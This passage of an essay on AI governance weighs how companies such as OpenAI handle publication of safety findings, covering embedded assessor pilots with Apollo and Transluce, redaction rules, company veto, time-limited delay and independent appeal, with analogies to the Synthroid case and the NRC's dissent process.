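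The new pilots' publication terms are better than those OpenAI has sometimes imposed. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post, which amounts to a company veto. In the pilots, Apollo and Transluce write their own reports, and OpenAI may ask for redactions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which allow redactions of confidential information but not "simply because a finding is unfavorable". This written rule against withholding findings to avoid embarrassment would have decided the safeguard case.

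Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in more detail. OpenAI receives the report before publication and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may tell readers if the redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It may take disagreements over redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the complete report. It will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI declined. But it cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and the public has no other way to learn about faults in those models.

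Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns.

These arrangements could fulfil much of a duty to share, but they are less useful to a researcher who already has a finding. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If the researcher in the safeguard case told an Apollo assessor about the filter, the assessor would have to test it herself or wait for OpenAI to confirm it. The rule sensibly keeps evaluators from publishing office rumours. But when Apollo cannot verify a claim itself, the rule also lets the company decide whether the public may hear what its employees have said. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo's only remedy is to report that it declined.

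A researcher might not even be free to talk to outside assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees matter because "they tell you what you're missing". She also criticised the assessors' lack of access to the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such assessments, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

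In September, Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Korbak called this an overpromise that OpenAI was quietly withdrawing. Transluce, which agreed to the terms, says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz largely agrees but is glad the pilots are happening at all, because nobody forced OpenAI to run them.

The pilots are also short, with Transluce's lasting six weeks and Apollo's four months. If a researcher discovered a weak filter the week after Transluce's pilot ended, it would have to wait for the next agreement. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a study by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. But even a continuous assessor works on the questions in its agreement, which may not cover a filter on a released product.

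Yet assessors have one clear advantage over a researcher who is free to publish, because their organisations can criticise OpenAI without any of their staff losing a job there. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. The three dismissed researchers had no comparable right as employees.

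### Veto, delay and appeal

A company that wants to keep a single procedure still has to decide how much power the procedure gives it over a researcher's paper.

Under a company veto, the researcher may publish only if the company agrees. This protects secrets well and is roughly the norm in industry. Its main fault is that the company can block publication by doing nothing. Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, compared the thyroid drug Synthroid with cheaper versions and found them equivalent. Her contract with the manufacturer required its written consent to publish. The company attacked her methods for years, and in January 1995 she withdrew her paper shortly before a medical journal was due to publish it. The paper came out in 1997, after the company relented under public pressure. During those years, patients went on paying more for a drug that her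 results suggested was no better.

A time-limited delay would let the researcher publish after a deadline, like the 90-day one in software security. OpenAI accepts this idea for outsiders. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, written from the outsider's position, gives developers advance notice of serious flaws where this is likely to reduce harm, but keeps Transluce free to publish. It applies the usual procedure for security flaws only to weaknesses that attackers could exploit and that have a feasible technical fix, and treats most problems with models' behaviour separately.

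A delay suits the safeguard case. The managers would have time to repair the filter and warn customers, and the paper would then appear even if it embarrassed them. A delay works badly for a finding that stays dangerous, and for a training method that will be as valuable to rivals in 90 days as it is now. A company could list the kinds of detail that it may remove permanently, but its managers would decide what belonged on the list, so they would again have a conflict of interest.

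An independent appeal addresses that conflict. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets employees file a "differing professional opinion" when they disagree with the agency on a safety question. A panel reviews the opinion, and one of its members comes from a list the employee proposes. She can appeal the result to a senior official and ask for the file to be made public. The process is not fully independent, because the panel members still work for the agency, but the managers whose decision she disputes do not make the final one.

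OpenAI could set up a similar appeal process with few changes. Transluce can already take disagreements over redactions to the Safety and Security Committee, and OpenAI could let its own researchers do the same. Anthropic would have to create a process, because the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot overrule a refusal to publish. At either company, the panel would need a member who understands the research and owns no shares in the business. It would also need a deadline, or an appeal would become another way to delay a paper indefinitely.

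The designs work best together. A company could combine an appeal with a 45-day deadline like the one in the offer-letter clause. To withhold anything for longer, the company would have to persuade the panel that publication would harm people outside the company or reveal a genuine trade secret, and the panel could order it to release the rest. This would keep a single procedure and spare the researcher from judging alone whether her finding was dangerous. She would still have no general freedom to publish, but she would be entitled to a reasoned decision from someone with no stake in the matter.

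A duty to share findings does not oblige a company to adopt this scheme, because the company could publish everything important in its own reports. But a company that instead asks the public to trust it with a veto should at least say how many safety papers it blocked each year and why.

A researcher who won an appeal would also have to keep working for the managers she had defeated. They might give her dull projects, or dismiss her a year later over an unrelated breach of policy. Either side would find it hard to prove whether the appeal was the reason. The company could ask the appeal panel to review any dismissal of a researcher who had appealed.
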